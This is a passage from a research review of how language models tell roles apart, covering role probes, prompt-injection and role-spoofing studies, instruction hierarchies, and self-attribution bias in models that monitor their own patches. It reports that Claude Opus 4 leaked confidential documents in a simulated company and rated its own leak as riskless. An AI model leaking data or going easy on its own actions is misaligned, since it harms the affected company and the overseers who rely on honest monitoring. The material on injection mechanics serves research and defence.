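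The marker has some effect in every row. Changes in probabilities near 100% look small, so odds show the size of the effect better. For gpt-oss-20b, the odds that a token was user text fell from more than 300:1 under the correct marker to about 7:1 under the tool marker. For gpt-oss-120b, they fell only from about 7:1 to 6:1. These figures are rough because the published scores are averages over many tokens, but they suggest that the marker moved gpt-oss-20b's hidden states considerably, though not enough to change which role scored highest. Ye and colleagues similarly describe markers as "weak offsets" to style, and scores for text without markers often fell between those for the two marked versions.

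For the system role, position matters more than style. When the researchers shuffled unmarked conversations and inserted a correctly marked system prompt at token 100, the prompt scored only 5% as system text in gpt-oss-20b, while unmarked text at the beginning scored close to 100%.

### Whether probe scores predict behavior

The probe's scores were related to the model's behavior. In the paper's tests of prompt injection, where an attacker plants text to make a model act against its instructions, attacks succeeded far more often when the probe scored the planted text as the role it imitated.

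The researchers also tested conflicts that involved no attack, giving gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts in which the system and user messages contained incompatible instructions. Before the model answered, they used the ratio of its system score to its user score to predict which instruction it would follow. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The ratio predicted the model's choice moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction from the number of tokens.

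In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) later adapted the probes to two other models. They compared 2,000 prompt injections per model with 1,000 harmless inputs, and recorded separately which injections the model had obeyed.

| AUROC against harmless inputs | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|
| Injections the model obeyed | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Injections the model didn't obey | 0.631 | 0.757 |
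| All injections | 0.707 | 0.770 |

The scores were higher for injections that worked, as role confusion predicts, but the difference was small on Gemma. A method based on attention, which measures how much the model draws on the untrusted text just before it answers, did better on the successful injections (0.949 and 0.887). Gupta and Tembey also used the system score, whereas the original attack tests used the user and reasoning scores. They call their version exploratory, so it supports the original finding only indirectly.

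Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) checked this more closely in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. They rebuilt the original probes for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, tried more than 100 configurations for each model, and kept the best. They then trained new probes on whole conversations of random tokens with correct markers. The new probes were much better at detecting text that imitated another role inside a tool message. They caught more than 99% of the cases that had misled the model at least once, with no false alarms.

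This result weakens the case for using the original probes as measuring tools but strengthens the underlying claim. Random tokens have no style, so the new probes could learn only from the conversation's structure. Yet they too assigned text that imitated a role to that role, and some of the test cases copied only the content of another role's messages. The original probes seem to be a noisy measure of something the hidden states do contain.

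### Why a model would learn to use style

A model could rely on style even when a reliable marker is available, because ordinary training does little to favor the marker. Users' messages sound like users and have the user marker, so judging by style and reading the marker produce the same answer and the same loss. Edelman and colleagues show that the marker is easy to use in principle, because a transformer with only two layers can find the latest real marker and read the role after it.

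They illustrate this with a small network that has to decide whether the previous message came from a user or a tool. Each token $x$ gets a content score

$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{D_u(x)}{D_t(x)}$$

where $D_u(x)$ and $D_t(x)$ are the token's probabilities in user messages and tool messages. A positive score favors the user. Let $C$ be the average of these scores over the part of the message that the network reads, and let $r$ be +1 for a user marker and −1 for a tool marker. Leaving out how the network chooses where to look, its decision depends on

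$$z = (1 - w)\,C + w\,r$$

The network treats the message as the user's if $z$ is positive. The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the marker counts. On ordinary conversations, $C$ and $r$ almost always have the same sign, so a wide range of values for $w$ would work equally well.

Edelman and colleagues designed this version by hand, but they also trained small networks on artificial conversations. Networks trained on normal examples were almost perfect on those, but followed the content when it conflicted with the marker. When the researchers added training examples in which the two conflicted and the marker was right, the networks stopped making this mistake but began to treat imitations of message boundaries as real.

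Qwen3.5-27B, a large model, changed in much the same way. Before fine-tuning, when asked whether a snippet came from a tool result, it was right every time on ordinary conversations but wrong every time when part of a tool result read like a message from someone else. After fine-tuning on similar conflicts, it answered all of these questions correctly, including for types of imitation it hadn't trained on.

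Other models differed considerably on a version of the same question. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it fooled OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more often than fake formatting did. The results also depended on how the researchers worded the question. So reliance on style varies with the model and its training, and the strong form of the view, that role boundaries don't exist inside these models, is overstated.

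### How gpt-oss-20b fits both findings

Li and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both tested gpt-oss-20b, and their results seem incompatible at first. Li and colleagues found that the role marker alone gave neutral text a self-index and determined whether the model claimed to have written it. Ye and colleagues found that a user marker did not change the reasoning score of text written in a reasoning style.

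The difference is that Li and colleagues held style fixed, while Ye and colleagues put the marker of one role on text that strongly resembles another.

The formula for $z$ shows how one model could produce both results. Suppose $w$ is 0.5, so that content and marker have equal weight, and the text has a tool marker. For a neutral text, $C$ is 0 and $z$ is −0.5, so the marker determines the answer. If the text sounds like a user and $C$ is 2, its tokens are typically about seven times as likely in user messages as in tool messages. Then $z$ is +0.5, and style determines the answer. Without the marker, $z$ would be 1, so the marker lowers the score but doesn't change the answer. The same reasoning would apply to a choice between assistant and user.

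The role probes are evidence for this account, since they could learn to tell identical passages apart only because the markers changed the hidden states. Markers also affect gpt-oss-20b's behavior. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that moving one of two conflicting instructions from the user message to the system message made the model 20 percentage points more likely to follow it.

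The studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b who had written a message and let it reason before answering, whereas Ye and colleagues read its hidden states partway through the network. The model might represent a passage as reasoning while reading it, and still conclude after some thought that the user had sent it.

A joint test would vary style and marker independently. Researchers could write the same facts in several versions, from neutral to unmistakably assistant-like and from neutral to unmistakably user-like, and put every version behind every marker. This would include user-like text behind the assistant marker, which neither study tried. That combination matters for prefill because an assistant turn invented by a developer may not sound like the model. For each item, the test should record the probe score, the model's answer about who wrote the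 text, and the model's behavior in a task that depends on the author, such as the number-guessing game. The most useful result would be how strong the style has to be before it overrides the marker.

Tests also need to vary who actually wrote the text, because a model's own replies are the best examples of its style. Half of the assistant-like texts should therefore come from another model imitating that style.

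Such a test could usefully compare Qwen3.8-27B, which has the self-index, with its predecessor Qwen3.5-27B, which misleading content fooled every time. If the self-index helps a model resist style, Qwen3.8-27B should withstand stronger imitations than Qwen3.5-27B. The comparison would be fair only if both models' assistant turns included the empty reasoning block, or neither did.

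## The view that order and message boundaries outweigh role

Role markers separate speakers, and developers also train models to give some roles more authority than others. A model that goes by the markers should therefore follow a system message over a conflicting tool result wherever the two appear. According to the view in this section, the outcome depends more on the order of the two texts, and on whether they were in the same message, than on their roles.

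The evidence comes from conflicts between instructions, so it bears on authorship only indirectly. A model could correctly identify who sent an instruction and still follow a different one. But if changing the order of two texts changes which one the model follows, and changing their roles does not, the model is making little use of the role markers.

### The authority developers intend for each role

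In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared the chat models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. An email assistant, for example, might follow instructions in a message to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The researchers proposed giving system messages the highest privilege, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and finally tool outputs.

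The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If the system message tells the model to act as a car sales assistant and the user asks for Spanish, the model should answer in Spanish. Wallace and colleagues therefore made two kinds of training examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

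They tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%, and its resistance to jailbreaks, which the training examples didn't include, improved by more than 30%. It also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks. Although the design assigns a place to the model's own outputs, none of the training sets they describe puts the conflicting instruction in an assistant message.

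OpenAI later used the same idea for its open-weight models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the models rank roles, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The conflicts the card describes in training again involve only system, developer and user messages.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is stricter about the bottom of the ranking, and gives assistant and tool messages no authority at all.

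| Source of the text | Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss | Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system message | No separate role | Highest | Below the Spec's fixed rules |
| Developer's instructions | Highest | Second | Below system |
| User | Medium | Third | Below developer |
| Assistant | Lower | Fourth | None |
| Tool output | Lowest | Fifth | None |

Under OpenAI's Spec, the model collects every instruction in the system, developer and user messages, then drops any that conflict with a higher authority or that a later message at the same level replaces. So order matters even under these rules, since the later of two conflicting user messages should prevail. The rule refers to later messages, not to later lines within one message.

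A tool result can direct the model only if someone with authority has delegated that power, for example when a user asks the model to follow the steps in a file. The Spec also tells the model not to let its own previous messages affect how it interprets higher-level principles.

The Spec defines the assistant role as text sampled from the language model, but it also lets developers invent assistant messages. The role has no authority, which limits the harm from this mismatch, because a developer or attacker who invents an assistant turn can't use it to give orders.

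OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version adds guidance on how models should use memories to understand what people want.

Models don't fully follow these rankings. In one of OpenAI's tests, the system message forbids the model to say something like "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and the user tries to get the model to say it anyway. gpt-oss-120b passed 78% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 64%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's o4-mini. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) trained models on a five-level hierarchy, because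 published methods had stopped at three or four levels.

### Five instructions that conflict

A failed test of this kind doesn't show what went wrong, because a system prompt differs from a user's message in three ways: it comes first, has the system role, and reads like a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these differences by keeping the wording of each instruction fixed and changing only how it reached the model.

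The WhoWins benchmark has 1,080 scenarios. Each contains a task and up to five instructions that no reply could satisfy together, for example about which tool to call first or where to write a file. The results cover 1,887,356 replies from 14 open-weight models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. Code scored every reply, so the results don't depend on another model's judgment.

In one trial, the task is to write the response body for a web service's accounts page, and five instructions each specify a different style of field name. The system message contains an operator policy specifying camelCase and a repository configuration specifying PascalCase. A user message specifies kebab-case. The assistant then calls a tool that reads a configuration, and the result specifies capitals joined by underscores. The user then states the task. A final message in the user role, which begins "Your saved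 note from an earlier session", specifies snake_case.

Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, called the tool again and wrote the field names in capitals. It followed the tool result, which ranks last in both of OpenAI's orderings and has no authority under the Model Spec.

The researchers wrote the assistant's first tool call in this trial into the history, so it is a prefill. But none of the five instructions is in an assistant turn. WhoWins therefore measures how models treat operators, users, tools and labeled notes, but not how they treat instructions presented as their own earlier words. Adding the same line in an earlier assistant message as a sixth source would test this. A model that follows the Model Spec should ignore such a line unless someone with authority has told it otherwise.

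Each of the twelve Qwen models ran with reasoning off and with it on, while the two gpt-oss models always reason, for a total of 26 configurations. The table gives the range within each family. All rates are shares of decided replies, meaning those in which the model carried out one of the trial's instructions.

| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the first of two lines in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
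| Followed the first of two lines in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Followed the later line when user, tool and note conflicted | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| Followed an operator line that came first | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| Effect of the real system or developer role on an operator line sent first, tool and file tasks | −6 to −49 points | −9 to −30 points | −11 to −14 points |

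### One message or two

The first two rows come from a test with only the user's line and the saved note. Laddha and colleagues sent both in the user role, in both orders. Every configuration usually followed the first line when the two were in the same message. Putting each line in its own message lowered the share that followed the first by 20 to 61 percentage points, and 16 of the 26 configurations then usually followed the later message.

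The role marker was "user" throughout and the wording was the same, so neither can explain this change. When two lines are both marked "user", the boundary between messages can therefore reverse which instruction a model follows.

Merging the lines also put them in the message that stated the task, which could have contributed. But another result suggests that sharing a message is enough on its own. When the operator policy and the repository configuration conflicted inside the system message, where the task never appears, the models followed the second line only 11 to 36% of the time, and all 26 configurations favored the first.

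The preference for later messages can be reasonable. A user who sends a second, conflicting request has usually changed their mind, and under the Model Spec, models should assume this when the two messages have equal authority. By that standard, the gpt-oss models did worse than most of the Qwen models, because they followed the first message slightly more than half the time.

However, a model could score 50% either by choosing at random or by always obeying the user over the note, since each comes first equally often. The gpt-oss models may have been responding to the label on the note rather than ignoring order. When the user and the tool result conflicted, they followed the user in 77% (20b) and 69% (120b) of decided replies, so they do distinguish between some sources.

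Anthropic's API merges consecutive assistant messages. If Claude's assistant turns behave like the user messages in this test, which nobody has shown, merging two of them could change which one has more influence. A harness might likewise change a saved note's effect by placing it in the same message as the task.

### A policy in the system message

The hierarchy's clearest prediction is that the operator's line should prevail over anything from a user, a tool or a note. Laddha and colleagues put that line first, in the system message on Qwen and in the developer message on gpt-oss, and put the conflicting line later.

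All 24 Qwen configurations followed the operator less than half the time. gpt-oss-20b followed it in 63% of decided replies and gpt-oss-120b in 76%.

A line is at a disadvantage when its message comes first, so a low rate of following an early operator line could reflect its position rather than its role. Conflicts among the user, tool and note lines provide a rough baseline. In those conflicts, Qwen3-8B without reasoning followed the earlier line 16% of the time. It followed an early operator line only 7% of the time, so the system role didn't help at all. For Qwen3.5-122B with reasoning, the corresponding rates were 33% and 37%. For gpt-oss-120b, they were 49% and 76%, a gain of 27 points.

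This is good evidence that some models give weight to the role. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developer messages over user messages, which would explain the difference. But the two families also differ in chat format, and the study includes only two gpt-oss models, so the comparison can't isolate training as the cause.

The gpt-oss figures also leave out many replies in which the model took no action. When every usable reply is counted, gpt-oss-120b followed the operator 51% of the time, still well above the 30 to 31% for Qwen3.5-122B. gpt-oss-20b dropped to 35%.

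Moving the policy to the end helped in both model families where the researchers could test it (Qwen 3.5's template rejects a system message that isn't first). On Qwen 3, the operator's rate rose by 20 to 48 points but reached a majority in only 3 of 10 configurations. On gpt-oss, a developer message sent last prevailed about 88% of the time, compared with 54 to 63% for the same words in a labeled user message in the same position. Because the position was the same, gpt-oss was clearly responding to role as well as order.

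Most of these instructions were a single line, which makes them easy to compare but unlike a real system prompt. In 50 scenarios, the researchers embedded each line in realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words. The rate for an operator line sent first fell by 15 to 30 points on gpt-oss, while on Qwen it rose in some configurations and fell in others. So the high gpt-oss rates for bare instructions probably overstate how reliably the model would follow a policy inside a longer prompt.

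Users would rarely learn that a model had dropped an instruction. A search for fixed phrases found that at most 3% of decided replies in two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged.

### The same policy in a user message

One result seems to contradict the purpose of the system role. Laddha and colleagues put the same labeled operator line in either the real system message or a user message, in both cases before the conflicting line. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every configuration followed the line less often in the system message than in the user message, by 6 to 49 points. Even the gpt-oss models dropped by 11 to 14 points.

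The policy's position changed along with its role. All three chat formats write the tool descriptions into the system or developer message, so a policy in that message is next to them, while a policy in a user message comes after them. The drop could come from the role or from the policy sharing a message with a list of tools, and Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't distinguish the two.

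The format tasks ask for a particular style of output, such as the field names above, and offer no tools for the task itself. If the system role inherently weakened a policy, the same drop should appear in these tasks, but it appeared in none of the 26 configurations. So the system role probably isn't harmful in itself, and the tool definitions are a plausible cause of the drop.

Tools can't be the full explanation, at least for gpt-oss. Tools are also offered in ordering tasks, which ask the model to run three steps in a given sequence, and in tasks where the model must carry out or decline an action. On those two types together, the real developer role raised the policy's rate on gpt-oss by 19 to 26 points. Format tasks also differ from tool tasks in that the model writes its answer as text instead of making a call.

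Researchers could separate these explanations by adding irrelevant tools to the format tasks. If the drop then appeared, the tool definitions would be the cause. Researchers could also keep the tools but move their descriptions into a user message, leaving the policy where it was.

### How much order alone predicts

Laddha and colleagues also estimated how far a model's choices depend on order and how far on source. They fitted simple statistical models to conflicts between two lines, then used them to forecast conflicts among three or five. The forecasts with both factors amount to

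$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{\exp(p_i + s_i)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(p_j + s_j)}$$

Here $S$ is the set of conflicting lines, $p_i$ depends only on line $i$'s position among them, and $s_i$ is the strength of its source, such as the user or the tool. This form assumes that the odds between two lines stay the same when other lines join the conflict. Setting every $s_i$ to zero gives a forecast from order alone.

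The researchers scored these forecasts on a scale from 0%, for a uniform guess, to 100%, for a forecast that uses the actual rate at which each line prevailed in each arrangement. Forecasts based on order alone scored 50 to 62% on Qwen 3, 5 to 50% on Qwen 3.5, and 1 to 27% on gpt-oss. Adding source strengths improved the forecasts in 3 of 10 Qwen 3 configurations, 10 of 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations and both gpt-oss models.

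The view that order outweighs role therefore fits Qwen 3 well and gpt-oss badly. In this analysis, "source" combines role and label, so the improvement from adding source doesn't show that the models used the role marker itself.

The task's position also mattered. On Qwen 3, the later line's advantage was 17 to 29 points smaller when both lines came before the task than when the task came first or between them. Forecasts that included the task's position were better in all 26 configurations. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a line after the task may read as a correction to it. If so, the models aren't simply favoring recent text.

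Even a forecast based on the observed frequencies was right about the winning line in only 44 to 70% of replies. A single trial, like the one with the five styles of field name, is therefore weak evidence about how a model usually behaves.

### Priorities stated in plain words

Qwen models can rank instructions when the input spells out the ranking. In another test, the system message stated that lower priority numbers take precedence, and two conflicting lines had the same role and label but different priority numbers. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning off followed the rule in 94% of decided replies, though it had followed an early operator line in only 42%. The smallest models were close to chance.

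Reasoning usually helped, for example raising Qwen3.5-122B from 76% to 95%. But it had no consistent effect on whether models followed the operator's line. When the operator came first in the real system message, reasoning made models follow its line more often at four of five Qwen 3 sizes and less often at five of seven Qwen 3.5 sizes.

So at least the larger Qwen models can apply a ranking, and they don't disregard system messages in general, since the priority rule was itself in a system message. More likely, they lose the operator's policy because they have learned only a weak connection between the system role and precedence over later messages.

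Stated priorities aren't reliable enough to replace that connection. No configuration kept even two priority levels in order 95% of the time when replies that followed neither instruction counted as failures. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning obeyed the priority rule in 99% of replies that followed one of the two instructions, but in only 87% of all usable replies.

### Role training that teaches position

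Training meant to make a model respect roles can teach it to rely on position instead of the role markers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, noticed that the usual training and test examples always put the attack in the user message. A model could therefore pass by learning to recognize attacks, without checking who sent them.

They first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modeled on the instruction hierarchy. The system message contained rules for when the model should refuse, and an extra line instructed it to ignore those rules. The original model always refused when the extra line was in the user message, but refused 74% of the time when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning, the model refused more than 99% of the time in both cases. The training had made it more cautious and less sensitive to the role.

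To study this without attacks in the training data, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 ordinary examples. In each, the system message set a task, such as classifying a question, and the user's text could be read either as material for that task or as a separate request. The correct answer always treated the text as material for the task.

The trained model resisted many attacks it had never seen, but partly because it had learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions, whichever message contained them. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data corrected this, and the model's success rate against one set of attempts to extract the system prompt rose from 33% to 96%.

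The corrected model had learned another shortcut. Wang and colleagues put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction, still inside the system message. In a test where the user tries to make the model start its reply with a particular word, the model's success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. Adding similar sentences after the main instruction lowered the rate much less. The marker was the same in every version, so the model was treating the text nearest the start of the input as the privileged instruction.

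The added sentences had some meaning of their own, so the researchers ran two more tests to isolate the effect of distance. One inserted blank filler. The other left the text unchanged and altered only the position numbers, which a model uses to represent where each token is in the sequence. Both had the same effect. As the instruction moved further from the start, the model gradually stopped treating it as an instruction.

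Their remedy also uses position numbers. If the last system token has number $k$, the first user token normally has number $k+1$. They changed it to

$$k + 1 + d$$

with a gap $d$ of 256 or 512, and kept the order within each message. Every user token was then far from every system token. With the original training data, success against the same extraction attempts rose from 33% to 62% on Llama and from 70% to 92% on Google's Gemma-2-9b. Success against attempts to hijack the task improved less, from 33% to 37% and from 37% to 50%. Extra training of the delimiter tokens themselves, the part of the template that is supposed to carry this information, had little effect.

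Wang and colleagues suspect that models learn to rely on the start of the input more easily than on chat markers because pretraining makes them sensitive to the first tokens but gives them little experience with the markers. Their experiments used two small models and a narrow setting in which user text never counts as an instruction, so they don't show that larger models rely on the same shortcut. But role probes gave similar results in gpt-oss-20b, where they barely registered a correctly marked system prompt as system text when it was away from the start.

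Favoring text near the start can't be a general rule, because the Qwen models in WhoWins favored the later of two messages. The two results are compatible if each model learned whichever order was informative in its training. The privileged instruction always came first in Wang and colleagues' examples, while in ordinary conversations the latest message usually contains the request the model should answer. In both cases, a model could rely on order instead of the role marker, just as it can rely on style.

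## The view that a model favours text it actually produced

The fourth view is that a model treats text it generated differently from text written by someone else, even when both follow the assistant marker.

The main evidence comes from models that grade their own work, such as a coding agent reviewing its own patch (a proposed change to a program). Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models judged an action more leniently when it was in an assistant turn than when a user presented it. In most of their tests, the difference was largest for actions the judging model had generated itself. They call this self-attribution bias. It resembles an older finding, self-preference, but has a different explanation.

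### Self-preference and familiar text

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favor its own outputs over texts by others. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, one by the model itself and one by a person or another model. In one test the model had to choose the better summary, and in another it had to choose the one it had written. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

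Fine-tuning on 500 articles brought GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90% accuracy at recognizing their own summaries. The better a model recognized its summaries, the more it preferred them. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that a correlation couldn't prove it. Other researchers did not always find that models could recognize their own text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models chose whichever answer seemed best instead of recognizing their own.

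Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed an explanation that doesn't require a model to recognise its own text. They used conversations in which people had compared two models' responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

To explain such gaps, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

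$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens. Most of the models favored low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, they were about as likely to prefer another model's response as their own. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a preference for low-perplexity text would look like self-preference. But Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, which had the strongest bias, because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate its perplexity.

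More recent work suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether programs would pass particular tests whose results were already known. GPT-5 wrongly approved its own code on 38% of the tests the code had failed, compared with about 2% for code by unrelated models. A strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, which explains some of this. But GPT-5 still favoured its own code on tests that both its code and a comparison model's code had failed.

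Pombal and colleagues also looked at perplexity, using nine open-weight judges. Even among the most predictable programs, the judges wrongly approved their own code 1.48 times as often as other models' code. On two other benchmarks, the ratio was close to 1. Recognition mattered more in the programming test, where the ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it wrote but didn't identify.

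Some of the self-preference in earlier studies was probably ordinary error. A model that can't solve a problem may also grade answers to it badly, and so sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own worse answers an average 39% chance of winning, only about 7 percentage points more than it gave other models' bad answers. About half of the earlier results they rechecked remained statistically significant.

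In all of these studies, the judge compares different texts. Khullar and colleagues kept the text the same and changed where it appeared. For a judge $M$ and a text $x$, the quantity they measured is

$$\Delta_M(x) = r_M(x, \text{assistant turn}) - r_M(x, \text{user turn})$$

where $r_M$ is the rating, with higher numbers more favorable. A general taste for familiar text would raise both ratings of $x$ equally, so it would cancel out.

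### The same patch in three formats

Khullar and colleagues used three formats, which the table describes for a code patch.

| Format | Location of the patch | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Same turn | The assistant's current reply | Later in that reply |
| Previous turn | An earlier assistant message | In a new reply, after the user asks for it |
| Fresh user turn (baseline) | The user's message, in a new conversation | In the assistant's first reply |

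They varied the true author separately, using both on-policy and off-policy patches. A model's own turn could therefore contain another model's patch, or a user's message could contain the model's own patch.

The previous-turn format uses a prefill even when the patch is on-policy. The researchers saved the model's patch and inserted it as an earlier assistant message. A harness also resends old replies this way, but the researchers removed the reasoning that had led to the patch, so the history the model received differed slightly from the one it had produced.

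It is less clear whether the same-turn format used prefilled text. The methods section describes a single response containing both the patch and its rating, with no reused text. According to the limitations section, however, the patches came from a model that hadn't been asked for a rating. If so, this format also involved some prefilled text.

The coding tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that check whether a patch works. For a second set of tasks, Khullar and colleagues added code comments instructing the model to do something unsafe, such as build a database query that lets attackers insert commands. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions. They also tested risky email and browser actions, essays and multiple-choice questions.

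The paper counts ten models but names eleven, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All of them date from 2025 or earlier.

### How much more lenient the models were

On the SWE-bench patches, the researchers measured how well ratings separated patches that passed the tests from patches that failed. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh user turn, 0.92 in a previous turn and 0.89 in the same turn. This means that the judge ranked the failing patch above the passing one in about 11 of 100 pairs in the same turn, compared with about 1 in 100 in a fresh user turn. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for failing patches, the ones a reviewer needs to catch.

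These figures seem to describe GPT-5 rating its own patches. The caption of the relevant plot identifies GPT-5 as the on-policy judge and Claude Sonnet 4 as the off-policy judge of the same patches, but the main text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge in both cases. Either way, the figures come from one model and aren't an average across all ten.

The largest effect on a decision was in the tests with injected instructions. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation presented the patch as the judge's own. Khullar and colleagues don't name the model used in that setting.

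In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 leaked confidential documents by email. It sometimes rated the leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 when a user described it, but 0 when the leak was in its own turn. Shifts this large were five to ten times as common in the model's favour as against it.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 use more reasoning tokens before it rated the security risk of code didn't consistently help. This test covered only one model and one task, so it doesn't show whether more reasoning would help other models.

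Research on a similar technique also suggests that the benefit of a fresh conversation depends on the task. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommended having a model review its work in a new session that contains only the finished product, and reported that this caught errors better than review in the original session. A reanalysis in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found almost no difference. The new session scored 28.6% and the original session 27.1% (p = 0.26) on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. The original session also contains the user's request, which may help a reviewer find mistakes and offset some of the leniency.

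### Evidence against a pure role-marker account

In the coding tests, Khullar and colleagues had each model rate patches by itself and by the others. The shift $\Delta_M(x)$ was largest when the judge had written the patch $x$, and often close to zero when the assistant turn contained another model's patch. In the comparison that used GPT-5's patches, the off-policy AUROC was 0.99 in both assistant-turn formats. If the assistant marker alone had caused the leniency, the shift would have been about the same whoever wrote the patch.

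This result also helps to partly address a flaw in the design. The baseline puts the patch and the rating request in one message, while the previous-turn format puts them in two. Message boundaries can change which instruction a model follows, so they might change ratings too. But the boundary is the same for every author's patch, so it can't alone explain why the shift depends on the author.

Plain self-preference doesn't explain the coding results either. The LessWrong post *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves* reports that judges were hardly more lenient toward their own patches at baseline. This seems to conflict with the heavy self-preference that Pombal and colleagues found in GPT-5, but the two studies measured different things. The judges in the post gave each patch an overall rating, while Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that the code had failed,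 where excess leniency is easiest to see.

The judge was most lenient when its own text was in its own turn, so neither the role marker nor the text's author alone explains the coding results.

One reason for caution is the appendix's description of the cross-model tests, in which the judge "is told" that a different model generated the output. If the prompts contained such a statement, the off-policy judges had an author label that the on-policy judges lacked. This label probably wouldn't explain the whole difference, since stated authorship alone had little effect elsewhere in the paper, but it would confound the comparison.

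Second, the style of another model's patch may seem wrong for the assistant turn. The judge might then discount the marker because of the style, as Ye and colleagues would predict, without specifically recognising its own work. Testing the judge on a close imitation of its own code would separate these explanations. If the judge were equally lenient toward the imitation, resemblance would be enough, and real authorship would matter only because a model's own text matches its style most closely.

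A commenter on the LessWrong post raised the further possibility that the rated text appears twice in the model's context in the self-attributed formats. Researchers could test this by repeating the patch in the baseline.

### Risky clicks that the model didn't choose

The computer-use tests are evidence against this view. Khullar and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails, with actions that no judge had generated. The leniency should have disappeared in these tests if it required real authorship, but it persisted.

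An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), tested 65 high-risk scenarios by putting an action, such as clicking a phishing link, into the assistant's turn. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average risk rating fell from 82 at baseline to 61 in the previous-turn format. It fell by 15.6 points in the same-turn format. The marker and the conversation's structure were therefore enough to change the ratings.

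This result may differ from the coding results because a patch contains hundreds of small choices, such as variable names and comments, that could reveal another author, while a click on a link contains almost none. Without stylistic evidence against the marker, the model may treat the action as its own, just as some models identified neutral descriptions as their own when Li and colleagues put them in assistant messages. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is correct, the off-policy shift should shrink as the inserted actions become longer and more distinctive.

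The computer-use result has its own weaknesses. At baseline, the model rates an action that might happen, while in the other formats it rates one that has already happened. It might rate a past click as less risky because nothing bad followed it in the conversation. The study also excluded cases in which the model denied having taken the action or substituted a safer one. In those cases the assistant marker did not get the model to treat the action as its own, so excluding them probably overstates the marker's effect.

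The off-policy essays are harder to interpret. According to the paper, putting an essay in a model's own turn more often lowered the model's harm rating than raised it. But the paper's ranking of models by average shift, which runs from +0.74 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to −2.42 for Gemma 3 27B, puts seven of the ten on the self-critical side. Either a few large shifts outweighed many small ones or the ranking has its sign reversed. Either way, the essays are weak evidence about whether the marker is enough to make a model favour a text.

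### What real authorship leaves behind

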